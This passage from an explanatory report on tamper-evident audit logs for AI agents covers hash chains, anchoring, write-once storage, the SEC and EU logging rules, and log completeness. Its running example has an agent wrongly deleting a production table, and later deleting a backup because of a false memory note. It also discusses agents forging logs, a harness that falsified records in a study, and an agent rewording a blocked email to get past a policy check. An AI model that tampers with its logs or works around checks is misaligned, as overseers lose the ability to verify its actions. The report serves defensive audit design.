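*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* adds that a log's operator cannot easily abandon a fork. If the supplier requires every new root to extend the last one it accepted, the company has to maintain the false version for as long as the supplier keeps checking, and sending the wrong version even once would expose the fork.

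Crosby and Wallach say that a log is not tamper-evident at all if its operator knows nobody will audit it. Auditors don't need to check every root, because checking a random selection will eventually catch an operator who tampers regularly. But a company that never compares roots won't detect tampering this way, however good the log's cryptography is.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined a chain, Merkle trees and published roots in a recorder for agents and measured what each part contributes. Each event has eight fields, which might look like this for entry 120.

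| Field | Possible contents for entry 120 |
|---|---|
| Intent | The call the model proposed: `DROP TABLE customers` |
| Policy evaluation | The rules applied to the call, their version and their verdicts |
| Human approval | The engineer's identity, the request she saw, and the time, 14:02:05 |
| Execution | The command sent to the database: `DROP TABLE customers` |
| Effects | The database's reply: success |
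| Context provenance | The environment, production, and hashes of documents the agent had retrieved |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program and the database tool |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that assigned the task, if any, and the authority it passed on |

Recording intent and execution separately would show whether the wrong table came from the model or from a fault in the harness. The approval field would show whether the engineer had approved any deletion. The researchers left out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and versions, it may raise privacy and ownership problems, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

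The fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the relevant rule check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers devised both the incident and the questions, and they compared their recorder with plain text logs rather than an established audit product.

The recorder writes each event in a standard byte format, so that equal events always have equal hashes, and adds it to a chain. After every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root, *M*ₜ, with the result for the previous batch:

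*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next result no longer fits the one before it. As a form of anchoring, the full version also prepares each *R*ₜ for publication on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues used simulated logs of 10,000 events to test five versions of the recorder, each adding one part to the previous one.

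| Version | Median time per event | Slowest 1% take at least | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
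| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Compared with a plain text log, the full recorder added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper gives the overhead as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the recorder's totals. Either amount is negligible for an agent. Events that close a batch are the slowest, because the recorder also builds the tree and signs the message for the blockchain. The measurements do not include sending that message over the network. In a small check on 38 events from real coding runs, the added time was about 14 microseconds.

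This speed also helps forgers. At 48 microseconds per event, a program could rebuild a million-entry chain in under a minute, so the recalculation would not deter them.

The 90% in the table comes from trying each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end. The chain missed only the final event, so it would have caught 99.99% of single edits if the researchers had tried all 10,000 positions. But a forger can choose the position, and may well be most interested in the newest event.

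The Merkle version caught changes to the final event because the recorder had already stored the event's hash in a completed tree. This assumes that the forger edits the event but not the tree. Someone with access to both could rebuild both, and only the last row of the table covers such a forger. In the fork test, a second recorder produced a consistent alternative history, and neither the chain nor the trees revealed the fork. Anchoring exposed it at all ten positions because the new roots did not match the published ones.

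The test log also made the trees look slightly better than they would in live use, because its 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100, so every event was in a completed batch. A live recorder could have up to 99 newer events that are in the chain but not yet in any tree or published root. If an attacker took over the machine at that moment, he could remove those events, and only a copy on another machine would show that they had existed.

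Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting such a cut requires a copy stored elsewhere. They ran each detection test only once, with attacks from their own script, and used the real coding runs only to measure time. They did not try to steal the recorder's keys, exploit the checking program as Dörre and Ottenhues did with journald, or have an actual agent attack the log. They compared blockchain anchoring with simpler options, such as signed digests and time-stamping services, and argue that a blockchain is the only one that does not require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They did not test the simpler options, so the last row shows that an outside copy exposes forks, but not that a blockchain does this better.

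## Where the log is kept and who can vouch for it

An outside copy of a log's latest hash exposes forgery only if the forger cannot change that copy too. Where to keep the copy and the log therefore depends on who might want to falsify the record.

### The agent, an intruder and the operator

In the migration example, three parties might want to rewrite entry 120. The agent could do it after deleting the wrong table. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password could do it to hide a break-in. The operator, the company that runs both the agent and the log, could do it to shift blame onto the agent's supplier.

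The operator is the hardest party to guard against. Write isolation does not restrain it, because its staff hold the write permissions that the agent lacks. They can log in with their own passwords, so there is no break-in to detect. They can also wait until they know what a dispute is about and then change only the relevant entry.

The table assumes that the company has set up write isolation correctly.

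| Where the log is | The agent | An intruder with administrator rights on the agent's machine | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same machine, under another account | Cannot change it | Can change it | Can change it |
| Another of the operator's machines | Cannot change it | Has to break into that machine too | Can change it |
| Write-once storage in the operator's name | Cannot change it | Cannot change stored entries, unless he can lift the lock | Depends on who can lift the lock |
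| Any of these, with the latest hash lodged outside the company | Cannot change it | Outsiders can detect a change | Outsiders can detect a change |

The last row applies only to entries that the company wrote before it lodged the hash.

### Discs and object locks

Write-once storage prevents anyone, even an administrator, from overwriting or deleting data. Recordable optical discs do this physically, because the laser makes permanent marks. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, an online copy of NIST's control on audit records, lists recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as write-once media. Tape cartridges, USB drives and rewritable discs do not qualify, because their owner can switch the protection off.

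Keeping the log on a disc does not stop the operator from burning a second disc with a false entry 120 and throwing the first one away. An auditor could rule this out only if someone other than the operator had kept the original disc or knew its hash.

NIST treats write-once media as optional. Open Security Architecture, which republishes NIST's AU-9 control, labels two of the control's enhancements "High", meaning they belong to NIST's baseline for systems where a breach would do the most harm. These enhancements are storing the records on a physically separate system and protecting their integrity with cryptography. The enhancement for write-once media has no such label.

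Cloud providers now offer write-once storage as a setting, often called an object lock. The customer sets a date on a stored file, and the provider's software blocks attempts to delete or overwrite it until then. In Amazon's S3 storage service, the setting determines who can lift the lock early.

| Setting | Who can lift it early |
|---|---|
| Governance mode | Any user with a special permission |
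| Compliance mode | Nobody at the customer, including the holder of the account's master login |
| Legal hold, which has no end date | Any user with permission to remove holds |

Only compliance mode restrains the operator. The operator could still destroy the log by closing the whole account, though that would not let them forge it. Governance mode is enough to restrain an agent, as long as the agent's credentials do not include the special permission. A company should check this, because an agent using an engineer's cloud login may have the permission by accident.

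An S3 lock applies to one version of a file, and an administrator can upload another version under the same name. An auditor who downloads the newest version may therefore get a forgery, while the genuine log is still stored as an older version. The provider's record of when each version arrived should reveal the later upload, but it would not reveal a false log that the operator had written from the start alongside the true one.

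A lock also moves some trust to the cloud provider, whose engineers run the software that enforces it. That is acceptable if the provider has no stake in the dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same point about CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its customers' accounts. Customers can check CloudTrail files against digests that Amazon supplies, but they have to trust Amazon, so the check fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

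Write-once storage can fill up, since nobody can clear out old entries. NIST tells organisations to allocate enough capacity for the period they need to keep their logs. Its example responses to a full log are to overwrite the oldest records, shut the system down or stop recording. Overwriting is a poor choice for an agent's action log, because an agent could run enough harmless commands to push out entry 120 without permission to write to the log.

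### The rule for stockbrokers

Until recently, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, required stockbrokers that kept their records electronically to keep them exclusively in write-once form. The National Law Review dates the rule's electronic storage provisions to 1997 and notes that they named optical discs and microfilm.

The SEC added an alternative in October 2022. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide by its staff, a broker may now use a system that allows changes as long as it can recreate the original record. The system has to keep a time-stamped audit trail containing:

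1. every modification or deletion of any part of a record;
2. the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted it;
3. the identity of the person responsible, where there is one;
4. any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

Brokers had to comply from May 2023 and may still choose write-once storage. The SEC changed the rule so that many firms could meet it using the business systems they already had.

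If an administrator tried to change the time in entry 118 from 14:02:09 to 14:02:01, write-once storage would block the change. A system of the newer kind could accept it, but would keep the old time and record the administrator's name in an audit trail. This is just as useful to an investigator if the audit trail is sound. But the trail is also a log, and someone who controls the underlying database might be able to edit it. The audit-trail system therefore suits a regulator who can inspect the firm better than it suits a supplier who has only the firm's word.

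The SEC also changed who must promise regulators access to the records. Previously, a broker had to hire an outside firm that could download the records and would promise to provide them to regulators. Now one of the broker's own executives can make that promise. In either case, the promise is to hand over the records. An outside firm that can download a file does not necessarily know whether someone has altered it.

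### Four kinds of outside witness

A witness needs only the latest hash or Merkle root, and a reliable way to show later what it received and when.

In the simplest method, a signed digest, the company regularly signs the latest hash and sends it to the supplier. This requires almost no resources, but it helps only those who receive the digest, and they can detect a fork only by comparing their digests with one another.

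A timestamping authority is an organisation that accepts a hash from anyone, adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. The company can then show that its log existed in that form by that time, and a checker does not have to trust the company's clock. But the authority does not know how many versions of the log exist. The company could obtain valid timestamps for a true log and a false one at 14:04, and decide later which to produce.

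If the company submitted its roots to a public transparency log, like those of Certificate Transparency, anyone could see two conflicting roots for the same period. The log's operator could show different versions of the log to different people, so somebody would still have to compare copies.

A public blockchain spreads this job among many independent computers, which keep copies of the same ledger and follow shared rules for adding to it. In the Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues use a program of about 30 lines on such a ledger. For each batch of events, the program stores the batch's number and root, a link to the previous root, the time and the account that sent the root. If the same account sends a second root for a batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

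Their comparison of the options, slightly condensed, is as follows.

| Witness | What a checker has to trust | What the parties have to agree on beforehand | Cost per event | Whether the evidence survives the operator's failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operator | Not applicable | Zero | No |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose keys to accept | Negligible | If the operator delivered it |
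| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority | Low | If someone keeps copies |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log | Low | If someone keeps copies |
| Blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing | Medium | The root does |

The case for a blockchain is slightly overstated, because a checker still has to know which account on the blockchain belongs to the company. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' proposal, the operator publishes this separately, for instance in a signed statement. A company with two accounts could anchor the insurer's version of the log from one and the supplier's from the other, so the insurer and the supplier would need to agree on which account to check.

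The other witnesses also depend less on prior agreement than the table suggests. A court or an insurer that had never heard of a timestamping authority could look into its reputation afterwards and decide to believe it. A blockchain helps most when the parties distrust each other's choice of institution, perhaps because they are in different countries.

No witness preserves the log itself. The blockchain holds only a 32-byte root for each batch, so if the company loses or destroys the entries, the root shows only that a log once existed. An operator that knows its log is damaging may lose it deliberately. The supplier needs either a copy of the entries, encrypted if necessary, or a contract requiring the company to keep them in storage it cannot erase.

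### How long history stays open

Until a witness has the hash, the operator can rewrite recent entries and leave no sign. If a recorder closes a batch after *N* events, the events arrive every *t* seconds on average, and publishing the root takes *d* seconds, the first event in a batch stays exposed for about

*W* = *N* × *t* + *d*

Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated this window for an agent that produces one event per second, leaving out *d*. The agent in the migration example was slower, with five entries in 85 seconds, or about one every 21 seconds. The costs in the table are for 100,000 events.

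| Events per batch | Window at one event per second | Window at the migration agent's pace | Cost on Ethereum's main chain | Cost on a secondary chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 3.5 minutes | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 18 minutes | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 35 minutes | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 3 hours | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 6 hours | $688.50 | $0.23 |

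Ethereum is a large public blockchain, and a secondary chain processes transactions in bulk and settles them on the main one. The researchers sent 100 roots to a test version of one such chain and measured the computing work, which Ethereum counts in units called gas. Each root needed 91,800 units on average. They assumed a price of 30 billionths of an ether per unit on the main chain and an ether price of $2,500, so one root would cost

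91,800 × 0.00000003 × $2,500 = $6.885

A hundred thousand events in batches of 100 need 1,000 roots, which cost $6,885 in total. The secondary chain comes out 3,000 times cheaper because the researchers assumed a unit price 3,000 times lower. Both prices fluctuate, so the dollar figures are only illustrative.

Counting events is a bad way to decide when to publish. If the migration agent stopped work after entry 121, a batch of 100 might stay open until the next job, and the company could change entry 120 until then. Closing a batch every minute, however few events it contained, would fix this. At the same assumed prices, it would cost about $3.30 a day on the secondary chain and about $9,900 a day on the main one. A company with many agents could combine their roots into one tree and publish only the top hash, so the cost wouldn't have to grow with the number of agents.

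The operator also decides when to publish each root. A manager who learned at 14:03 that the `customers` table was gone could hold back the next root, blame a network fault, and rewrite the log in the meantime. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an outsider monitor whether roots arrive on schedule. The supplier could do this with a simple alarm. But real outages can also delay roots, so a late root would only be grounds for suspicion.

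If the recorder immediately sends each entry to locked storage that an intruder cannot unlock, he can tamper with an entry only in the seconds before it arrives, even if the company publishes a root only once a day.

### Whether a company needs a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues built their recorder around a blockchain, yet they conclude that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audit. A company that wants to know why its own table disappeared has no reason to falsify the log, but the agent, an intruder or perhaps a dishonest employee might. Write-once storage protects the log from all three if none of them can disable the write lock. Publishing a root hash would add an account to manage and another service that might fail.

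They also accept that a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two organisations that have agreed on an auditor. Most companies that buy an agent sign a contract with its supplier, and the contract could name the witness. In the migration example, a signed digest sent to the supplier every minute and a daily timestamp from an established authority would probably satisfy both sides.

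People outside the contract are in a weaker position. The 48,210 customers whose records vanished had no chance to choose a witness, and the company and its supplier might agree on a false version that suits them both. If the company had made the log's roots public, a customer's lawyer could check the log against them. A transparency log would work as well as a blockchain for this if the lawyer trusted whoever ran it.

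### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing employees for promotion, and systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that migrates a company's database would probably not be high-risk.

Three provisions deal with logs:

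- Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events have to be relevant to spotting risks, to monitoring the system after its sale and to overseeing its use. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives a minimum list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results.
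- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months.
- The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum, in paragraph 6, for the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system.

Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

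None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

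The three provisions do not mention tamper evidence. A provider could keep its logs for six months in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit and still comply with the wording of all three. The provisions also do not distinguish a log that the agent can write to from one that it cannot.

Official guidance goes further but is not legally binding. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), advises companies to protect records from unauthorised access, unwanted modification, loss and destruction. It suggests redundant servers, access controls and a separate copy for everyday reading, so nobody has to touch the original. In one of its examples, a professional independent of the system's development and administration is in charge of capturing the records, but the system administrator may manage their storage, which would leave the log open to the operator's own staff.

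More detailed standards are being developed. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. The European one, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, entered its formal comment stage in May 2026 and is listed for publication in May 2027.

### A draft format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) does make tamper evidence compulsory. It proposes a common format for agents' logs in which every log must have a hash chain and signatures are optional. Sharif submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It was an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. This version was due to expire on 29 September 2026, because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone replaces or updates them.

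The draft is an unreliable guide to the AI Act. It gives August 2026 as the date the logging duty takes effect, but the Digital Omnibus has since changed that date. It also attributes to Article 12(2) a requirement that logs conform to recognised standards, which is not in the adopted text.

A log in this format would not by itself satisfy a supplier who distrusted the company. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, the format has no outside anchoring, so the operator could rebuild the whole chain. The optional signature uses "the agent's private key". Sharif defines an agent as the whole software system, so the harness could hold that key where the model's commands can't reach it.

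To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the originals. Entry 120 would name the database tool and give the hash of its command, but an investigator would have to get the command itself from another store. If that store were gone, she could still hash `DROP TABLE customers` and `DROP TABLE customers_tmp`, formatted exactly as the recorder had formatted them, and see which one matched. She could do this only if she already had a good idea of what the command might have been.

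## What an intact log can still miss

A log can mislead an investigator even if she has the full command and its hash, and an outside witness confirms that nobody has changed either. Valid hashes establish the log's integrity, meaning that its entries are the ones the recorder wrote. They do not establish that the log is complete (contains every action that belongs in it), true (matches what happened) or sufficient (holds enough information to answer the question). In the migration example, the log could lack any of these properties even if every hash and signature passed.

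| Property | What might happen | What the log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A script the agent wrote opens its own connection to the database and deletes the `orders` table | Nothing about `orders` |
| Truth | The agent backs up `customers` first, and the file tool reports success although the write failed | "Result: success" for the backup |
| Sufficiency | The agent deletes `customers`, and the log has no field for approvals | The exact command, but no sign of whether anyone approved it |

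### Why a log cannot prove that nothing is missing

Suppose a log contains three deletions of production tables, each with an engineer's approval, and the company claims that an engineer approved every such deletion. The proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* compares two possible histories. In the first, no other production tables were deleted. In the second, a script also deleted `orders` without approval, over a connection the recorder did not cover. The recorder wrote the same entries in both histories, so the hashes, the signatures and any roots held by outsiders are also the same. An auditor who has only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "contradicted" would be wrong in the first history and "supported" in the second.

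The claim that an agent made no unapproved deletions is easier to refute than to support. A single deletion with no recorded approval refutes it, as long as the record of approvals is complete. Supporting it requires a record that would have shown any unapproved deletion, and the company's own log cannot be that record, however well the company protects it.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and making the program falsify those records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed every check in all 28 runs because the program computed the hashes from records that were already false.

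Records can also lose content without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, allows only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In one test, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls, either for this reason or for one other. The refused calls never ran, so a list of completed actions would have been correct, but an investigator who wanted to know what the model had attempted would have seen no sign of a gap. Dai and colleagues judged 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses misleading, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

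### Sequence numbers

If the harness numbers each tool call before sending it to the recorder, a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbering. An auditor who finds calls 1, 2, 3 and 5 knows that call 4 is missing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate counter for each of five channels: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegated tasks. A monitoring program can raise an alarm about a missing entry as soon as the next one on that channel arrives.

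The numbers do not help with the script that deleted `orders`, because its database connection is not a numbered channel. They also do not help if the component that assigns them omits the action, since it can give the unused number to the next call. Sardianos and colleagues accept that the guarantee covers only the channels they record. They have the operator sign and publish a list of recorded and known unrecorded channels before the system starts work. An investigator can then tell whether evidence has gone missing or nobody planned to collect it.

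Another safeguard is to write the entry before the action runs. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the system will not run an action until its entry is in append-only storage, so a crash cannot leave an action without a record. The paper calls this trail complete, which is true of the actions the system admits. But an entry written in advance cannot include the result, so the recorder has to add it afterwards in a second entry. If that second entry is missing, an investigator cannot tell whether the command ran.

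### Comparison with a second record

The systems that an agent acts on often keep their own logs. A database server, for example, can log each command it receives. An auditor can compare that log with the action log to find commands missing from the action log, as well as action-log entries with no counterpart on the server, which may describe something that never happened.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through an invented case about e-mail. The agent's log passes every check and contains three external e-mails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unrecorded route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor cannot tell which happened unless the gateway also records which program sent each message. For the same reason, a company should give its agent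 its own database account instead of letting it share an engineer's.

Dai and colleagues measured how well such a comparison works. They kept a second record, outside the harness, of all traffic with the model and of every process started and file changed. They fixed the rules for comparing the two records before the test runs. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 records they had altered in one place and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

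In an earlier test, 37 of 115 unaltered records triggered an alarm under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, and only one did after they added more. The comparison always caught newly written false text added by a model that knew the rules, but it missed all 35 of the model's attempts that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A stricter rule stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but raised a few false alarms.

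Reading the records carefully worked much less well than comparing them with the second account. Without that account, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the genuine ones. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records.

A second record helps only if the party under suspicion cannot also edit it, so an outside provider's copy is better evidence than a log from the company's own database. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched their own record byte for byte.

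### Attested hardware

Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise that their Agent Flight Recorder captures every action, and the log alone will not reveal an action that bypasses the recorder. As a future improvement, they suggest running the gateway that carries the tool calls in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields a program even from the machine's administrator. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the exact program it is running, a process called remote attestation. The agent's supplier could compare that statement with the published version of the gateway to confirm that nobody had removed the logging.

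Attestation shows which program ran, but not that every action went through it. Ensuring that requires the tools to refuse requests from anywhere else, for instance by giving only the gateway the database password. Dai and colleagues enforced a similar restriction on the agent's network traffic. They confined each of 84 runs to a network whose only exit was their logging program, and no outside connection succeeded. An attacker might still steal the hardware's signing key or find a route the designers overlooked.

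### When a tool reports the wrong result

The entry for the failed backup accurately records that the tool returned "success", but that doesn't establish that the file exists. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes a real failure of this kind from April 2026. An agent tried to save a technical report that included part of a redacted access key. A safety filter in the file tool detected the start of the key and silently rejected the whole document. A log of that call would contain the report's text even though the report was not on the disk.

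Such errors can arise anywhere between the model and the system it acts on. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) therefore treats the agent, the wrapper code, the programming interface and the tool as one chain, and warns that a successful call does not prove that the agent completed its task.

Agents often fail to notice when a tool returns a wrong value. In 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a fault as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Asking the agent to check after each call did not close this gap. Even the 58.8% overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported non-existent problems in 26.8% of cases. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents reused a false but plausible result in later calls in 42.2% of cases, but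 never reused an error message. One wrong result can therefore lead to a series of wrong actions, all of which the recorder logs accurately.

The remedy is to record evidence of the effect from a source other than the tool's reply. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before either the model or the harness's record received it, so the log of traffic with the model also contained the false result. But their second record included the test program's exit code, the number a program gives the operating system when it finishes. The exit code revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed. In the backup example, the recorder could check that the file exists and save its size and hash in a separate field from the tool's reply.

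### Five dimensions of an audit

A complete and accurate log may still lack information an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) divides the requirements for judging an agent's action into five dimensions.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary fields in each entry |
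| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | Share of the company's rules that the log can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions that an auditor can trace back to the person who set the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The log's place on the four-level scale described earlier |

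A log can fail on any one of these five dimensions and still do well on the other four. Suppose an agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewords the message and gets a person's approval. A log containing only the sent message would do well on the first dimension but poorly on the second, because an auditor could not tell whether the e-mail was routine or the result of working around the rule.

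A high percentage can also hide a serious omission. Suppose the migration log must hold four fields for each of its five entries but leaves out the command text for the three SQL calls. Those three entries are 75% complete and the other two are 100% complete, so the average is (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 85%. Yet nobody could tell from this log which table the agent deleted. Nian and colleagues leave the passing score for each measure to the company and give no guidance on setting it. They also have not audited a single system on all five dimensions.

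### How one missing field can prevent a verdict

Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about the third dimension. If deciding whether an agent followed a policy requires a field that is absent from every entry bearing on that policy, the policy is undecidable from the log. They admit that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of decidable. It matters in practice because whoever designs the log's format decides in advance which disputes the log can be used to settle.

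Suppose company policy requires an engineer to approve the deletion of a production table, by name, before it happens. An auditor looks for six fields in the migration log.

| Field | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Table deleted | `customers` (entry 120) |
| Environment | Production (entry 117) |
| Time of deletion | 14:03:12 (entry 120) |
| Who gave the approval | An engineer (entry 117) |
| Time of approval | 14:02:05 (entry 117) |
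| Table the engineer agreed to delete | Missing |

The engineer approved "migration 42". Her approval may have covered deleting `customers_tmp`, deleting `customers` by mistake, or no deletion. One more field in entry 117 would show which.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adds that somebody other than the audited party should record the approval. In its e-mail example, a user confirms a message by clicking in the agent's own chat window. The company's policy requires permission from a separate authorisation server for that recipient and that attachment, and the server has none on file, so the e-mail violates the policy. If the company had lost the server's log for that hour, the verdict would be undecidable, because a missing record does not prove that nobody approved. Sufficiency therefore also depends on completeness, since an empty field counts against the agent only if the log would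 have captured an approval.

The replay study mentioned earlier, from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect of missing approval fields. Its automatic checker had a rule that a deletion needs an earlier approval. In one run the agent called `confirm_for_deletion` before `delete`, and the checker correctly raised no flag. But the runs from AgentDojo, a widely used security benchmark, contained no approvals, so the checker could only flag every action of a risky type. It flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. Among harmless banking tasks, it flagged 79.2%, because ordinary banking also involves moving money.

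These were benchmark recordings, not designed as audit logs, so they do not show how often companies leave out approvals. Kekatos and colleagues propose a twelve-field format so that future recordings can support such rules.

### Recording what happens between tool calls

Shah and Kathrotia argue in a November 2026 paper that even a detailed log of tool calls omits too much, because many failures start when the harness moves text from one place to another. They identify eight kinds of transfer and have the harness write a hash-chained record for each.

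| Transfer | What happens | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result, file or web page enters the model's context | Its source and how far to trust it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories into the prompt | Hashes of everything it loaded |
| Compaction | A shorter version replaces older messages | Which names and user instructions it kept or dropped |
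| Memory write | The agent saves a note | The text the note came from, and who wrote it |
| Consolidation | Software merges or rewrites stored notes | Which old notes went into each new one, and on whose authority |
| Action | The agent changes something outside the harness | The approval behind it, and how often the agent has used that approval |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which saved versions of the files, transcript and memory it restored |
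| Delegation | The agent gives a task to a subagent | The permissions it passed on and the result it got back |

To test the idea, they wrote software that records all eight transfers and ran it on 240 multi-step trajectories. Half were normal. The other 120 each contained a deliberate fault, with 20 from each of six families:

- a planted instruction with a forged source;
- a user's instruction that compaction dropped;
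- an unauthorised claim that gained authority when the software consolidated memories;
- an approval that the agent used again after a rollback;
- a rollback that left old state in the model server's cache;
- a subagent that broke the limits on its permissions or on untrusted data.

They compared their records with a plain log of tool calls and with traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring software. In the table, recall is the share of faulty runs that a checker detected, and the last column is the share in which it found the exact step where the fault began.

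| Record | Recall | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Log of tool calls | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The tool-call log showed 20 of the 120 faults, and the full transfer records showed 118. The fixed checks missed cases where compaction had reworded a user's instruction and lost part of its meaning but kept every name a program could search for. The full version used a model to look for these cases.

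Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see which mattered most for finding the step. The share fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links that show where each piece of text came from. It fell to 65.0% without the approval and cache identifiers, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

The injected faults closely match the fields the researchers chose to record. For example, their format counts how often an agent uses an approval, and one family of faults consists of using an approval twice. Most of the faults also involve something a tool-call log does not cover, so that log scored low largely because of how the experiment was designed. The experiment shows that the fields work as intended, but not what share of real failures they would catch. The faults did not include a tool that falsely reports success. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the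 system needs broader testing with live models and that actions on unlogged channels remain an open problem.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark, independently supports part of their argument, though the effect was much smaller. A model trying to find the step responsible for a failure succeeded in 28% of cases when the trace included the inputs to each model call, and in 16% when it held only the outputs. Even with the more complete records, the model missed the step in most cases.

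### From a false note to a harmful action

Suppose the agent in the migration example starts a new session, finds the note "Migration completed", and deletes the previous night's backup to save space. The action log shows the command that deleted the backup, but the agent ran it because the note in its memory was false. If the agent opened the memory file with a tool call, the log also shows that call. If the harness put the note into the prompt automatically, there was no tool call to record, and the log shows the deletion without the reason for it.

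A log of actions alone therefore cannot show how a false memory led to an action. Shah and Kathrotia's record of context assembly would identify the note that the harness loaded, and their record of the memory write would show which session wrote the note and from what text.

Those links show that the model had the note, but not that the note affected what the model did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates what influenced an action from what justified it, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. To estimate influence, Sardianos and colleagues suggest replaying the run many times, with and without the suspect event, using saved tool responses so that the replays don't change any real systems. If the agent deleted the backup in 18 of 20 replays with the note and in 2 of 20 without it, the note's estimated effect would be 0.9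 − 0.1 = 0.8.

### Who reads the log

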